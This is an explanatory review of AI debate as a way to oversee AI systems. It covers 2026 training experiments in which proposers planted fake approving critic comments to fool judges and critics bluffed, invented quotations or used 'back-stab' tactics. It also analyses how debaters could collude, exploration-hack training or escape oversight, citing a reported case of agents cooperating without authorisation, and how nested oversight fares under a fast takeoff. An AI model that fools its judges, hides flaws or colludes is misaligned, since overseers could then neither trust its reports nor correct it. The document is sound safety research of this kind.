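At its peak, debate raised accuracy from a baseline of 72.6 per cent to 74.7 per cent, closing about 45 per cent of the gap to the 77.3 per cent ceiling. That gain is only two percentage points, and Kenton and colleagues consider it more important that accuracy did not collapse afterwards. Developers without an answer key can't see when accuracy starts to fall, so they don't know when to stop training.

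The evidence that debate had the higher peak is weaker than it looks. The researchers put the probability at 99.87 per cent, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. The calculation also pools three baseline runs with four debate runs that used different word limits or prompts, and the ceiling comes from a single run. Debate also took longer to reach its peak, partly because only half of the training went into writing solutions.

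Kenton and colleagues matched each side against slightly earlier and later versions of the other to look for the cycles of honesty and lying that Irving and colleagues had feared. The critic seemed to stop improving about a quarter of the way through training and the proposer at about 40 per cent, with no clear cycling. The versions were only 5 per cent of the training run apart, so the test could have missed a slower cycle.

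### How the proposer fooled the judge

In the baseline, the proposer learned to add approving comments, written as if by the judge or a critic, to its solutions. About 90 per cent of its solutions contained such comments by 30 per cent of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60 per cent. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

In one problem, a boss puts nine numbered letters on top of a secretary's pile, in order, during the day. Whenever there is time, the secretary types the top letter. By lunch, letter 8 is finished. In how many different orders might the secretary type the remaining letters after lunch?

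The proposer answered 128, which is 2⁷, the number of ways to choose which of letters 1 to 7 are still in the pile. It assumed that letter 9 always comes first after lunch, but the secretary might have typed it before lunch, or it might arrive after typing has resumed. If *k* earlier letters remain, there are *k* + 2 possibilities for letter 9, and adding these up over every possible pile gives the correct answer, 704. The proposer followed its wrong answer with invented approval from a critic called Bob, including "Bob can't find flaws", and added "Easy win". The baseline had no Bob, but the judge accepted the answer.

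When the proposer trained against a critic, it no longer behaved this way late in training, though it still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed. Two simpler remedies did worse than the baseline. Showing the judge two solutions to compare sped up hacking, and making the proposer write short numbered steps lowered its accuracy.

Tricks for fooling a judge may also carry over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill does. When Kenton and colleagues trained on only a fifth of the problems, the model trained on the answer key did noticeably worse on new problems. Models trained on the judge's verdicts lost less of their ability to win the judge's approval. One explanation is that the judge makes the same mistakes on many questions, whereas each kind of problem needs its own mathematics. Even a few problems where the judge can be fooled could then teach a model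 a trick that works on almost any problem.

### Keeping the critic in check

The critic also learned to exploit the judge's preference for long criticism. In preliminary runs without a word limit, its critiques grew much longer and it won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues conclude that "hacking the judge is probably the default result from training with debate" unless developers restrict the players.

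Limiting the critic to 50, 100 or 150 words, and reducing its reward in proportion to any excess, stopped it from dominating. At 150 words, though, it used bold type and emphatic language and occasionally gained the upper hand. Under a word limit, a critic that has found a subtle error may also not have room to explain it, even when a longer explanation would help the judge.

The limits did not make the critic honest. Its standard instructions were to put truth before winning and to confirm correct solutions. Early in training it often did so, but by the end it rarely conceded, because it received more reward when the judge rejected the solution. A different prompt, with instructions to give the strongest evidence against every solution, led to the same behaviour. The trained critic pointed out real gaps in the reasoning but also quibbled about the wording of problems, such as whether the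 numbers had to be real or could be complex.

Two of the published debates illustrate the difference. In one, the proposer calculated a lower limit for a quantity and wrongly assumed that the quantity could reach it. The critic explained why it could not, and the judge checked the explanation and rejected the answer. In the other, the proposer's answer was correct, but the critic claimed that its treatment of a special case was contradictory. The judge worked through the algebra and accepted the answer. Both verdicts depended on the judge's ability to check the critic's argument.

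#### A weaker judge and a chance to reply

Kenton and colleagues then made checking harder by preventing the judge from reasoning before its verdict and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. The critic now mostly bluffed instead of examining the mathematics. It invented quotations and falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the question, using capital letters for emphasis. The judge was easily swayed, and although its MCC was still more stable than without a critic, it was much less stable than the standard judge's.

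Letting the proposer give a rebuttal made the weakened judge's MCC more stable and brought the proposer's accuracy close to the level reached with the standard judge and no rebuttal. The rebuttal made no difference with the standard judge, which was already performing well. Extra turns had also added little in the earlier experiments with untrained debaters.

In its rebuttals, the proposer answered the critic's bluffs with capital letters and accusations of its own. Even so, the judge focused more on the mathematics than it had without them. The researchers treat this as tentative evidence in favour of longer debates, but admit they had hoped for better behaviour from both sides.

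#### Instructions to mislead

In another test, the proposer was prompted to hide a subtle mistake in its solution and give a wrong final answer. At first it complied, sometimes clumsily, and one solution included the words "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". As training continued, it ignored the instruction and solved the problems properly. Peak accuracy was similar to that of models with ordinary prompts, and debate again preserved the judge's performance better than the baseline did.

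This probably happened because solving the problem was an easier way to win than defending a wrong answer, which supports the central claim of debate for these problems. But the same training overrode the critic's instructions to be honest, so it favoured whichever behaviour earned more reward. When the prompt told the critic to mislead the weakened judge, the critic kept inventing errors throughout training, and the judge kept believing them.

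Kenton and colleagues call this a mild test. A model instructed to deceive has no goal of its own that the deception serves, and it can stop following the instruction. They have not tested a model that learned to deceive in earlier training.

#### Learning to persuade the judge of the truth

The critic's performance levelled off early, so the researchers checked whether it lacked the necessary ability. They held the proposer fixed and trained only the critic, this time using the answer key. The critic learned to classify solutions as correct or incorrect reasonably well when rewarded for doing so, but it improved only slowly when rewarded for leading the judge to the right verdict.

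The critic could therefore learn to recognise right answers faster than it could learn to convince the judge of them. The judge's verdicts may have been too noisy to learn from or too hard to change. The task also differed from ordinary debate because the critic had to persuade the judge to accept correct solutions as well as reject wrong ones.

### Better answers from a misled judge

Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment in *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B to propose and criticise solutions to the harder problems in the MATH mathematics dataset. The judge was either the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B or an untrained copy of the Qwen model. Debates had either two or four statements, and the critic always spoke last.

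With the smaller judge, debate produced more accurate answers than training without a critic, but less accurate ones than training on the answer key. With the stronger judge, all methods performed about equally well because that judge could tell correct solutions from incorrect ones almost perfectly.

In the four-statement debates, the smaller judge's accuracy fell sharply after the first 50 training steps because it increasingly rejected correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language. It also learned what Wells and colleagues call a "back-stab", in which it agreed in its first critique that the solution was correct, then declared it wrong in its last statement, when the proposer could no longer reply. The stronger judge's verdicts worsened in the same way, but more slowly.

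Training can still improve the proposer when the judge becomes less accurate, because it compares several attempts at the same problem. Suppose the judge at first accepts 90 per cent of correct attempts and 30 per cent of wrong ones, a gap of 60 percentage points. If the critic's attacks reduce these figures to 20 and 5 per cent, the gap is still 15 points, so training continues to favour correct answers. If the proposer instead finds a trick that gets 97 per cent of correct answers and 95 per cent of wrong ones accepted, the gap is only 2 points, and perfecting the trick increases its reward more than improving the mathematics does. These numbers are hypothetical, but they illustrate why a dishonest critic may do less damage to accuracy than a dishonest proposer.

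Wells and colleagues acknowledge that developers who want only good answers might accept this trade-off. But the same model acts as both proposer and critic, so the model people eventually use has also practised deceiving a judge. Neither research team tested whether this deception appears outside debate. The DeepMind researchers cite work by MacDiarmid and others in which reward hacking led to broader misalignment.

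Wells and colleagues urge caution about their positive result. Their plots show a single run of each method, and they spent more effort on the debate prompts than on the baseline prompts. They suggest penalising the critic when the proposer can show that a criticism is spurious, or having both sides make their final statements at the same time. They don't know whether these changes would make debate reliable or just lead to subtler failures.

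### Selection instead of training

Training runs are expensive and hard to compare, so some researchers have imitated training by selecting from many attempts. Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) did this for the research group Arcadia Alignment in *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each problem, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker model then read the debate about each solution and estimated how likely the solution was to be correct.

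Suppose the proposer draws *n* solutions at random from a pool of *N* and submits the one with the highest score. If the solutions are ranked from 1 (the lowest score) to *N*, the chance of submitting the one ranked *r* is

(*r*/*N*)ⁿ − ((*r* − 1)/*N*)ⁿ.

Drawing once from 50 solutions gives a 2 per cent chance of selecting the top-ranked one, and drawing ten times gives an 18 per cent chance. Researchers can use the same method to select the critiques that most reduce the judge's confidence, so they can strengthen either side separately.

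The main tests covered 28 programming problems, visual puzzles and proofs in Lean. When the proposer selected solutions using only the judge's opinion, accuracy fell on the programming problems even though the judge approved of the solutions more. Accuracy on the puzzles rose by about 20 points. Adding a critic reversed the drop on the programming problems and improved accuracy on the proofs. A rebuttal raised accuracy further on the programming problems and puzzles but lowered it on the proofs.

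Making the critic stronger had no significant effect overall. A critic that had never been optimised to win was about as useful as one selected for its success, which challenges a central reason for self-play. However, the sample was too small to rule out a modest benefit, and Gould and colleagues suspect that a strong critic might matter more if the proposer were under greater pressure to fool the judge.

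#### A persuasive counterexample

Among programming problems, stronger critics helped mostly on those where they could produce a numerical counterexample. In one example from Gould and colleagues, the proposer guessed a formula for the average number of steps a random walk takes to visit every point in a network. The formula fails for a line of three points when the walk starts at the middle one.

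The first step always leads to one end. Two steps later, the walk is equally likely to be at the other end or back at the same one. The expected number of remaining steps, *x*, therefore satisfies *x* = 2 + *x*/2, so *x* is 4. The correct total is 5, but the proposer's formula gives 6.

A weak critique gave a value of 6 for this case and concluded that the formula happened to work there. The judge then gave the solution a 59 per cent chance of being correct. A stronger critique gave a value of 4 and concluded that the formula was wrong, which lowered the judge's estimate to zero. The researchers present this as a successful counterexample. The solution was indeed wrong, but so was the critic's figure, and the critique still convinced the judge. Rewarding it would reinforce the faulty calculation along with the correct verdict.

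### Why the results differ

| Study | How the model improved | Length of critiques | Accuracy of answers | Effect on the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenton and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | At most 50 to 150 words | Rose and stayed high | Reliable for longer than without a critic |
| Wells and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | At most 768 tokens, or several hundred words | Rose | Rejected more correct answers |
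| Gould and colleagues | Selection | One to three paragraphs | Higher with a critic than without | Harder to fool on programming and proofs |

Kenton and colleagues argue that Wells and colleagues used problems that were too easy. The Qwen model could already solve most of them, and Kenton's group thinks this is why Wells's group limited its reasoning to 768 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Kenton's group's own model still had to learn both how to solve the problems and how to criticise solutions.

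Wells and colleagues instead blame the rules, because the critic speaks last and is rewarded only when the judge rejects a solution. Those rules alone can't explain the difference, since both also apply in DeepMind's main experiment. DeepMind's critic also came to dominate when DeepMind removed the word limit, and even short critiques could mislead a weaker judge. The most likely explanation is that DeepMind's main runs combined short critiques with a judge that could check them. That would fit the finding in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that debate helps when the judge verifies the critic's claims. Nobody has yet varied both conditions in a single experiment.

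The results also differ on whether the critic has to be trained. In DeepMind's preliminary runs, a critic that never changed produced results similar to or worse than the baseline, whereas Gould and colleagues found that an unoptimised critic was enough. This may be because Gould and colleagues used selection, which can only choose among solutions the model already writes. In a long training run, the proposer can learn new tricks that defeat a fixed critic and use them on every problem. Gould and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect tricks that generalise in this way.

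### What mathematics leaves untested

In mathematics, researchers can measure whether the judge is right, but the judge's job is also unusually manageable. A critic can often point out an algebraic error in 100 words, and the judge can check it by calculation, while a serious flaw in a research plan might take several pages to explain. Kenton and colleagues expect persuasive or sycophantic arguments to be harder to tell from sound ones when a question has no objective answer.

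The gap in ability between the judge and the proposer was also small. DeepMind's judge could solve about two thirds of the problems alone, and the trained proposer solved about three quarters. Both were Gemini models with similar designs and training, so the results are weak evidence about how people would judge systems far more capable than themselves. The debates also did not narrow a dispute over many turns, which the theory requires.

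Rewarding only the final answer also caused a problem, because a proposer can reach a correct answer through faulty reasoning. A judge who notices a mistake still has to find out whether the answer is right, often by solving the problem independently, work that debate was meant to spare them.

In an October 2026 review of the training experiments, Carro and colleagues call preventing exploitation of the judge an open challenge. Without an answer key, developers would still notice a critic that won almost every debate, and they could tighten the word limit, but a critic that won a believable share of debates by bluffing would be much harder to notice. Wells and colleagues suggest regularly checking the judge on some questions with known answers. That would reveal a trick only if the debaters also used it on those questions.

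## Collusion between the debaters

Debaters collude when one knows that the other's claim is false but leaves it unchallenged because both want the judge to believe it. The critics in the training experiments failed in the opposite way, by attacking too much.

Suppose a company asks two AI debaters, Alice and Bob, whether a new program for monitoring its AI systems works. Alice says it does. Bob knows of a case in which it fails, and he could explain the case in two sentences that the judge would understand. But both debaters would rather have less monitoring, so Bob doesn't mention it, and the company installs the program.

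### What counts as collusion

Debaters collude when they act together for an outcome both prefer, at the expense of the judge's accuracy. *Collusion is just cooperation that you don't like* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, uses the word more broadly, arguing that no neutral definition separates collusion from the teamwork that developers want. One commenter objected that collusion means a secret agreement, and the reply was that friends who secretly plan a surprise party are colluding only if the guest hates parties. In debate, secrecy matters less than whether the judge ends up misled. Agreement alone isn't collusion, since the rules allow both debaters to give the same answer.

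Three other problems can also leave the judge without a warning.

If Alice and Bob are copies of the same model, they may share a blind spot. If neither notices the flaw in Alice's answer, Bob isn't choosing to hide it, and a larger reward for exposing lies would not help him find it. A model with different training might notice the flaw.

In exploration hacking, a model avoids certain behaviour during training so that training can't reinforce it. UK AISI gives the example of debaters that withhold certain good counterarguments to keep people from learning about them. One debater can do this alone, even if the other believes its own answer and doesn't know about the plan.

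Irving and colleagues worried that a very capable debater might tamper with the software so that both sides win every time. They pointed out that the other debater, Bob, could win by reporting the attempt. This works if Bob cares only about the current debate, but if he also cares about later ones, he has a reason to stay quiet. Over ten debates against an equal opponent, he can expect 5.5 wins if he reports the tampering in the first debate, and nine or ten if he lets it succeed.

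| Problem | Does Bob know what is wrong? | Does it need both debaters? | Are their rewards still opposed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collusion | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Shared blind spot | No | Both miss the flaw, but neither chooses to | Yes |
| Exploration hacking | Usually | No | Yes |
| Tampering | Possibly | No | No |

Collusion, a shared blind spot and exploration hacking can all produce the same transcript, in which Alice makes a false claim and Bob doesn't object. To tell these causes apart, developers would have to find out whether Bob could have spotted that the claim was false and why he didn't say so.

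### Why the rewards are opposed

Debate's zero-sum rule is meant to stop the debaters from both gaining by colluding, as two shops can by agreeing to keep their prices high. Only one debater can win, so if Bob stays silent about Alice's lie, he gives her the win.

If debaters remember earlier debates, they might find it easier to collude, just as shops can fix prices more easily when they deal with each other every week and can punish each other for breaking the agreement. Irving and colleagues argue that repetition doesn't change the best way to play, because a series of zero-sum games is still zero-sum. Two equally skilled debaters have 100 wins to divide over 100 debates, and each can expect 50 by arguing as well as possible every time. If they agreed to take turns winning, each would still get 50. If they agreed that one should win 60, the other would get only 40 and would do better to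 refuse.

Irving and colleagues rejected a shared reward for honesty because a judge can reward only what looks honest. If one debater exposed the other's lie, they would no longer both look honest, and the debater who exposed it would lose the shared reward. Debaters would therefore have an incentive not to expose each other's lies.

### What the defence assumes

Suppose Alice has told a lie and Bob knows it. If he exposes the lie, he wins the debate, which is worth 1 to him. If he stays silent, he loses but receives *v*, the value he places on the judge accepting the lie. Opposed rewards are therefore enough to make Bob expose the lie when *v* is less than 1.

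| Situation | Exposing the lie | Staying silent | Bob's better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob cares only about winning (*v* = 0) | 1 | 0 | Expose |
| Bob would slightly like the lie to succeed (*v* = 0.4) | 1 | 0.4 | Expose |
| Bob badly wants the lie to succeed (*v* = 3) | 1 | 3 | Stay silent |
| *v* = 0.4, and each debater gets a bonus of 0.7 if both seem honest | 1 | 1.1 | Stay silent |

Without a bonus, Bob does better by staying silent only if *v* is greater than 1. Since silence loses him the debate, *v* has to come from something he wants outside the game, such as weaker monitoring. This is collusion only if Alice wants the same thing, because if she lied only to win, Bob chose to stay silent on his own.

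The judge may also fail to recognise a sound objection. If the judge accepts Bob's objection with probability *p*, exposing the lie is worth *p* + (1 − *p*)*v* on average, because the lie may succeed anyway. Compared with silence, Bob gains

*p*(1 − *v*).

The debater still does better by speaking whenever *v* is below 1, but he gains less when the judge is weak. If *v* is zero, he gains 0.9 by speaking when the judge recognises nine sound objections in ten, but only 0.1 when the judge recognises one in ten. A judge who can't follow the arguments therefore gives debaters less reason to oppose each other.

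Repetition becomes a problem once the debaters share an outside goal. Suppose they alternate, with one lying and the other staying silent. Each still wins half the debates, and each also gains *v* in every debate. Bob would gain an extra 1 − *v* immediately by exposing a lie, but he would end an arrangement worth *v* per debate. If *v* is 0.1, he does better to keep the arrangement if he expects at least ten more debates. Irving and colleagues' argument about repeated games doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that the debaters care only about winning. Such an arrangement would be harder to maintain if the debaters started every debate with no memory of earlier ones.

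### How training could remove silence

The value *v* affects what Bob prefers, but it isn't part of the training reward. Bob loses if he stays silent and usually wins if he happens to mention the flaw, so training makes him more likely to mention flaws, whatever he prefers. With enough debates, even a Bob with a *v* of 3 should learn to expose lies.

This works only if Bob sometimes mentions the flaws he knows about. Suppose training includes 10,000 debates in which he knows about a flaw. If he mentions it one time in a hundred, training has about 100 examples to reinforce. If he mentions it one time in a million, there is about a 1 per cent chance of even one example. If he never mentions it, training has nothing to reinforce, no matter how long it continues.

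Exploration hacking could therefore protect collusion from the training that should remove it, so UK AISI's safety plan requires evidence that the debaters aren't passing up large rewards. UK AISI acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to obtain this evidence reliably. To deliberately leave lies unexposed, a model would have to recognise which arguments training might reinforce and avoid them consistently, even though language models normally choose their words with some randomness. This may be difficult for current models but not for more capable ones.

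One defender of debate argued in a forum discussion that even a schemer, a model that hides its real aims, would have to argue as convincingly as it could on most inputs. Training would remove any other behaviour, unless the model avoided exploring better arguments. On this view, debate could be good enough to supervise schemers slightly smarter than people, if occasional failures did little harm.

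The phrase "most inputs" still allows rare collusion. Suppose Bob argues as well as he can in 9,999 debates out of 10,000 and stays silent in the other one, where the lie matters most to him. His average reward falls by at most 0.0001, so developers are unlikely to notice. Training could still correct him if he sometimes spoke up in those cases, but it would have few opportunities. A research assistant that hides one flaw in 10,000 may be tolerable if people can undo its mistakes, but the same rate could be disastrous if the hidden flaw is in the test developers use to decide whether to release a much more capable system.

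### Yudkowsky's argument

*AGI Ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022) argues that playing AIs off against each other stops working once they can reason about each other's code. Yudkowsky writes, "Any system of sufficiently intelligent agents can probably behave as a single agent."

His argument doesn't require the AIs to want the same thing. He imagines one AI that secretly wants to make staples and another that secretly wants to make paperclips. People ask the first to design a technology and the second to check the design for danger. The first AI could commit to giving half the universe to any checker that approves its design. If the paperclip AI can verify the commitment, it may prefer half the universe to whatever people would give it for an honest report. In the example with Bob, such a promise would raise *v* above 1 even though Bob had no interest in Alice's goal.

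People can't make the same kind of deal because they can't reason reliably about a superintelligence's code. *AGI Ruin* therefore predicts that twenty superintelligences with different goals would naturally cooperate with one another but not with humanity.

The deal works only if the checker can verify the commitment, which Yudkowsky says excludes human-level intelligences. Two debaters with roughly human abilities could still collude if they already shared a goal, but they couldn't rely on this kind of bargain. The argument is most relevant to debate between systems far more capable than people, though it leaves open how capable they would have to be.

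The bargain also has to benefit both debaters. If two AIs had exactly opposite goals, any gain for one would be an equal loss for the other, and they would have no reason to cooperate. Debate makes the debaters' rewards exact opposites, but a trained model may have goals other than its reward, and the goals of two such models are unlikely to be exact opposites. The case for debate therefore depends on training controlling how the models behave, even if it doesn't fully control their goals.

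Some forum readers replied that an alliance between AIs with different goals would not last, because each would eventually try to overpower the other. They argued that one AI might therefore do better by siding with people from the start, especially if it partly shared human aims. This possibility doesn't make people safe, because the AIs' alliance would only need to last until people lost control, and the AIs might still trust each other's commitments more than people's promises.

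### Drexler's reply

In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, Eric Drexler, a researcher known for his work on nanotechnology, argues that highly capable AIs will not necessarily collude. The piece adapts part of his earlier report for the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. He traces his argument to a conversation around 1990 in which the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky urged him to publish it.

Drexler argues that collusion becomes harder when there are more participants, when they differ in knowledge and purpose, and when a single defector can ruin it. He proposes dividing large tasks among many specialised systems. Some would compete to propose plans, and others to find problems with them. People would choose a plan with advice from AI systems, and separate systems would carry it out and monitor the results. Developers would limit communication between the systems and give each one only the information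 it needed.

In Drexler's view, a system considering whether to deceive people under these conditions would recognise a serious risk, because it might not know which other systems would check its answer or whether any of them shared its goals. One honest report could be enough to expose the deception, so developers would not have to trust any single system completely.

Drexler claims that some arrangements can resist collusion, so finding one that fails doesn't refute him. His conditions for resisting collusion can also be compared with standard debate, in which two copies of a model argue before a judge.

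| Drexler's condition for making collusion harder | Debate between two copies |
|---|---|
| Many participants | Two debaters |
| A single defector can ruin the plan | Yes, if the judge recognises a sound objection |
| Different training, knowledge and goals | The same weights |
| Limited communication | Each debater reads the other's statements |
| Separate decisions, with little knowledge of past ones | Possible if debaters keep no memory between debates |
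| Little shared knowledge of the wider situation | Unlikely for models trained on much of the web |

Debate makes collusion harder in one important way, because one debater can expose the other without anyone else's help. But it has only two debaters, with little diversity between them, which makes collusion easier. One forum reader found Drexler convincing on preventing collusion in large, carefully designed groups of AIs, but agreed with Yudkowsky about debate between two. The reader expected collusion there to become almost certain as the debaters became superintelligent.

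Drexler expects diversity and limited communication to prevent collusion even among large groups of superintelligent systems, while Yudkowsky expects sufficiently intelligent agents to find a way to cooperate. Neither provides a measurement of the level of ability at which a particular arrangement stops preventing collusion.

### When the judge is also an AI

Some readers of UK AISI's plan, which relies on an AI to simulate some of the human judgements, worried that the debaters might collude with this AI judge as well as with each other. One reader imagined all three AIs deciding that escaping human control was worth more than any reward in the game, like three prisoners who escape together after a dictator orders two of them to compete and the third to judge.

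The zero-sum rule doesn't protect against this. It makes one debater's gain the other's loss, but it doesn't limit how the judge divides the reward between them. In the earlier formula, Bob gains *p*(1 − *v*) by exposing a lie. If the judge always ignores sound objections, *p* is zero and Bob gains nothing. Training can't correct his silence either, because objecting then brings him no more reward than staying silent.

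A member of the UK AISI team acknowledged in the discussion that the plan barely addresses this kind of collusion. They suggested that the judge could be much less capable than the debaters, perhaps too weak for exploration hacking, because it would need human-level ability only in a narrow area. But a weaker judge is more likely to misunderstand an honest objection.

People can also check the judge, a model that predicts human verdicts. Irving and colleagues proposed showing some debates to both a person and the judge to see how often they agree. This could reveal that the judge regularly ignores sound objections, but not that both debaters left an objection out, because the person would see the same incomplete debate.

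### One model or two

Developers can reduce some of these risks by choosing different debaters, but most alternatives make another part of debate harder.

Using two copies of one model as the debaters keeps the capability gap between them close to zero, and developers only have to train one model. But the copies are likely to share blind spots. If training has given the model a hidden goal, both copies have it, so Bob has reason to want Alice's lie to succeed. Each copy can also predict what the other will do by considering what it would do itself.

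Debaters with identical weights won't necessarily collude. Copies of a Go program have identical weights but still compete, because they are trained to win and there is little else in the game to pursue. Language models, however, learn about the world outside the debate and may acquire preferences about it before debate training begins. The success of self-play in Go is therefore only limited evidence that debaters won't collude.

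Using identical copies also makes it easier to let each debater read the other's activations, as Irving and colleagues suggested. To keep one debater from learning to control the other this way, they proposed that training treat Alice's past activations as fixed, so it could not adjust them to change Bob's next move. But access to activations wouldn't make a colluding debater report its opponent's lie, and it might help the two work out whether they could rely on each other.

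Debaters from different developers are less likely to share the same hidden goal or make the same mistakes. But they might have learned from much of the same data, and weaker monitoring might serve both their goals even if those goals differ. Training two models also costs more than training one, and may reintroduce the capability gap between debaters.

Developers could instead train the current model against earlier versions of itself. Irving and colleagues mention this as a possible remedy for cycles in which debaters forget how to catch lies. They note that the first AlphaGo program used it, though its successors did not. It might also help against collusion if an earlier version still exposed flaws that the current one had learned to ignore. But the earlier version would probably be weaker, and it could already have the same hidden goal.

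Another proposal in the 2018 paper uses a new pair of agents for each step of the debate. Later debaters then have less reason to defend an earlier debater's lie. But the judge has to decide who did better at each step, which may be much harder than judging the debate as a whole. In Go, for example, a novice can count the final score without knowing which moves were mistakes.

More critics could also help if they behaved independently. Suppose each critic has a 30 per cent chance of exposing a particular lie. With ten independent critics, the chance that at least one exposes it is

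1 − 0.7¹⁰,

or about 97 per cent. If the critics are identical copies that always make the same choice, the chance is still 30 per cent. Additional critics would also produce more false objections, so the judge would have to be able to tell which ones were sound.

### How little direct evidence there is

The arguments about whether debaters would collude are almost entirely theoretical. Irving and colleagues, UK AISI, Yudkowsky and Drexler report no experiments in which trained debaters with opposed rewards colluded against a judge. They also report none in which researchers gave such debaters a strong reason to collude and they did not.

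The 2026 training experiments provide some indirect evidence for the zero-sum defence, because opposed rewards clearly discouraged critics from agreeing even with correct solutions. But the debates were mostly about mathematics problems, where a wrong answer probably served no goal that both debaters had outside the game, so *v* from the earlier example was probably close to zero.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an August 2026 investigation by the research groups METR and Redwood Research, which found that OpenAI agents had cooperated without authorisation during a test of their hacking skills. The agents weren't arguing against each other before a judge, and one agent's success apparently didn't lower another's reward, so they could gain from helping each other. The rules of debate are meant to prevent this.

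The cooperation is also less surprising given how developers train such agents. *Collusion is just cooperation that you don't like* points out that agents learn to coordinate on large programming tasks that no single agent could easily finish. It would be hard to teach them this without also enabling them to cooperate when people don't want them to. The agents also rarely seemed motivated to hide what they were doing from people, so the case provides little evidence about whether AIs would deliberately keep a secret from a judge.

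The post recommends studying the ability to collude separately from the tendency to do so. It describes a plan to build models that are especially good at coordinating, so that researchers can see which safeguards work against them. A similar experiment for debate could give the debaters a shared goal that conflicts with accurate answers, then train them with opposed rewards. Researchers would first need to confirm that each debater could find the relevant flaws when working alone. They could then measure whether the debaters exposed those flaws more often as training continued, as the theory predicts. A positive result would apply most directly to goals researchers had deliberately given the models, and less certainly to goals a model had acquired without anyone knowing.

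## What a fast takeoff adds

Debate could fail in all three ways even if AI improved slowly. Debaters that took thirty years to build could still outmatch their judge, and debaters can learn to bluff or collude however fast AI improves. A fast takeoff makes these failures more likely because each new system may be much stronger than whatever supervises it, and because people have less time to notice a failure and repair the method.

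The worry about outmatched judges depends mainly on the size of each jump in capability, because a judge who copes with a slightly stronger debater may fail against a far stronger one. The worry about persuasion depends more on how much time researchers have. Google DeepMind's researchers, for example, needed preliminary training runs to discover that their critic required a word limit. The worry about collusion depends on both. The bargain Yudkowsky describes requires AIs that can verify each other's commitments. Researchers may catch some clumsy early attempts if that ability develops over many generations of AIs, but they may get no such warning if it appears in a single jump.

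### The size of each step

Few people expect human judges to supervise a vastly superhuman debater directly. A common plan is nested oversight, in which a trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted supervisor of the next. Engels, Baek and colleagues tried to calculate how often such a chain would succeed in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025).

They used Elo ratings, the chess system that Khan and colleagues had also adapted to debate. Each model has a rating for its overall ability, taken from the public leaderboard Chatbot Arena. It also has two ratings for each oversight task, one as the overseer and one as the system trying to get past the overseer.

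Engels and colleagues expect skill at a task to depend on general ability in three stages. Below some threshold, a player has no skill, like a toddler at chess. Above it, skill rises linearly with general ability. Beyond a second threshold, further ability makes no difference, as in noughts and crosses, where two perfect players always draw.

To test debate, Engels and colleagues had two models defend opposite answers for three rounds before a model judge. They treated the debaters as the systems trying to get past oversight and the judge as the overseer. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, the judges' ratings rose with their general ability, but the debaters' ratings stayed flat. Engels and colleagues had expected the debaters' ratings to stay flat because as the debater defending the false answer gets better, so does the one refuting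 it. Two other sets of questions gave similar results, and on a fourth neither judges nor debaters improved much.

The experiment can't show what happens when a debater is a thousand points above its judge. It covered only 13 models, whose general ratings differed by at most 274 points, and used 20 questions from each set. If the debaters' line stayed flat at every level of ability, a wider gap between debater and judge would do no harm, and a sudden jump would be no more dangerous than a small step.

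The judges' success rate is also less encouraging than the slopes. Engels and colleagues estimate that debate would succeed 51.7 per cent of the time across a gap of 400 points, compared with 50 per cent for a judge who tossed a coin. They assumed that the debaters would argue against each other, but acknowledge that advanced systems might cooperate to deceive the judge.

### How many steps to take

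The same equations show why intermediate generations can help. Suppose that overseers and the systems they supervise both gain one point of task skill for every point of general ability, and that an overseer beats a system of equal general ability 91 per cent of the time, a 400-point advantage. These values are invented, not the ones measured for debate.

If developers split a general gap of *D* points into *n* equal steps, and one failure ruins the whole chain, the chance of success is

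[1 + 10^((*D*/*n* − 400)/400)]^(−*n*).

For a gap of 1,200 points, the results are:

| Steps | Gap at each step | Chance that each step succeeds | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,200 points | 1% | 1% |
| 3 | 400 points | 50% | 12.5% |
| 6 | 200 points | 76% | 19% |
| 12 | 100 points | 85% | 14% |

With three steps, the gap at each step cancels the overseer's advantage, so the overseer has an even chance of winning each one. Six smaller steps work better. With twelve, each step is safer still, but there are twice as many chances to fail as with six, and the overseer loses 9 per cent of the time even against a system no stronger than itself.

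A discontinuous takeoff removes some or all of the steps. If one jump of 600 points replaces three of the six steps, the chance of success falls from 19 to 11 per cent. If one jump covers the whole gap, the chance falls to 1 per cent.

These odds are poor even when progress is smooth. Developers would gain much more from a better method of oversight than from more steps. If the overseer beat an equally able system 99 per cent of the time, oversight would succeed 83 per cent of the time over seven steps, but still only 9 per cent in a single jump.

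Engels and colleagues also found that when the supervised system has the advantage over an equally able overseer, one step is best, because the overseer will probably lose at each extra step. In that case, a discontinuous takeoff does no additional harm, since the chain would probably have failed anyway. Intermediate generations are useful only if oversight already works well between near-equals, and Irving and colleagues' central claim is meant to secure that condition for debate.

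The calculation has several limitations. It treats the steps as independent, although Engels and colleagues point out that real errors might build up or partly cancel. They also told their models to deceive instead of training them to do so. Winning one contest doesn't show that the system being supervised will be a trustworthy overseer in turn.

### When models judge models

A fast takeoff can still include intermediate generations of models. Twenty small steps could fit into a single year if each model judged its successor at machine speed. Developers wouldn't need a new kind of judge, since the judge in DeepMind's training experiment was already a weaker model from the same family as the debaters.

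In a fast takeoff, developers would lose the chance to have people thoroughly check each new generation of models. If a thorough check takes two months and people can do only one at a time, they can check six generations a year. If twenty arrive in a year, the developers must either slow down or trust fourteen models that nobody has checked thoroughly.

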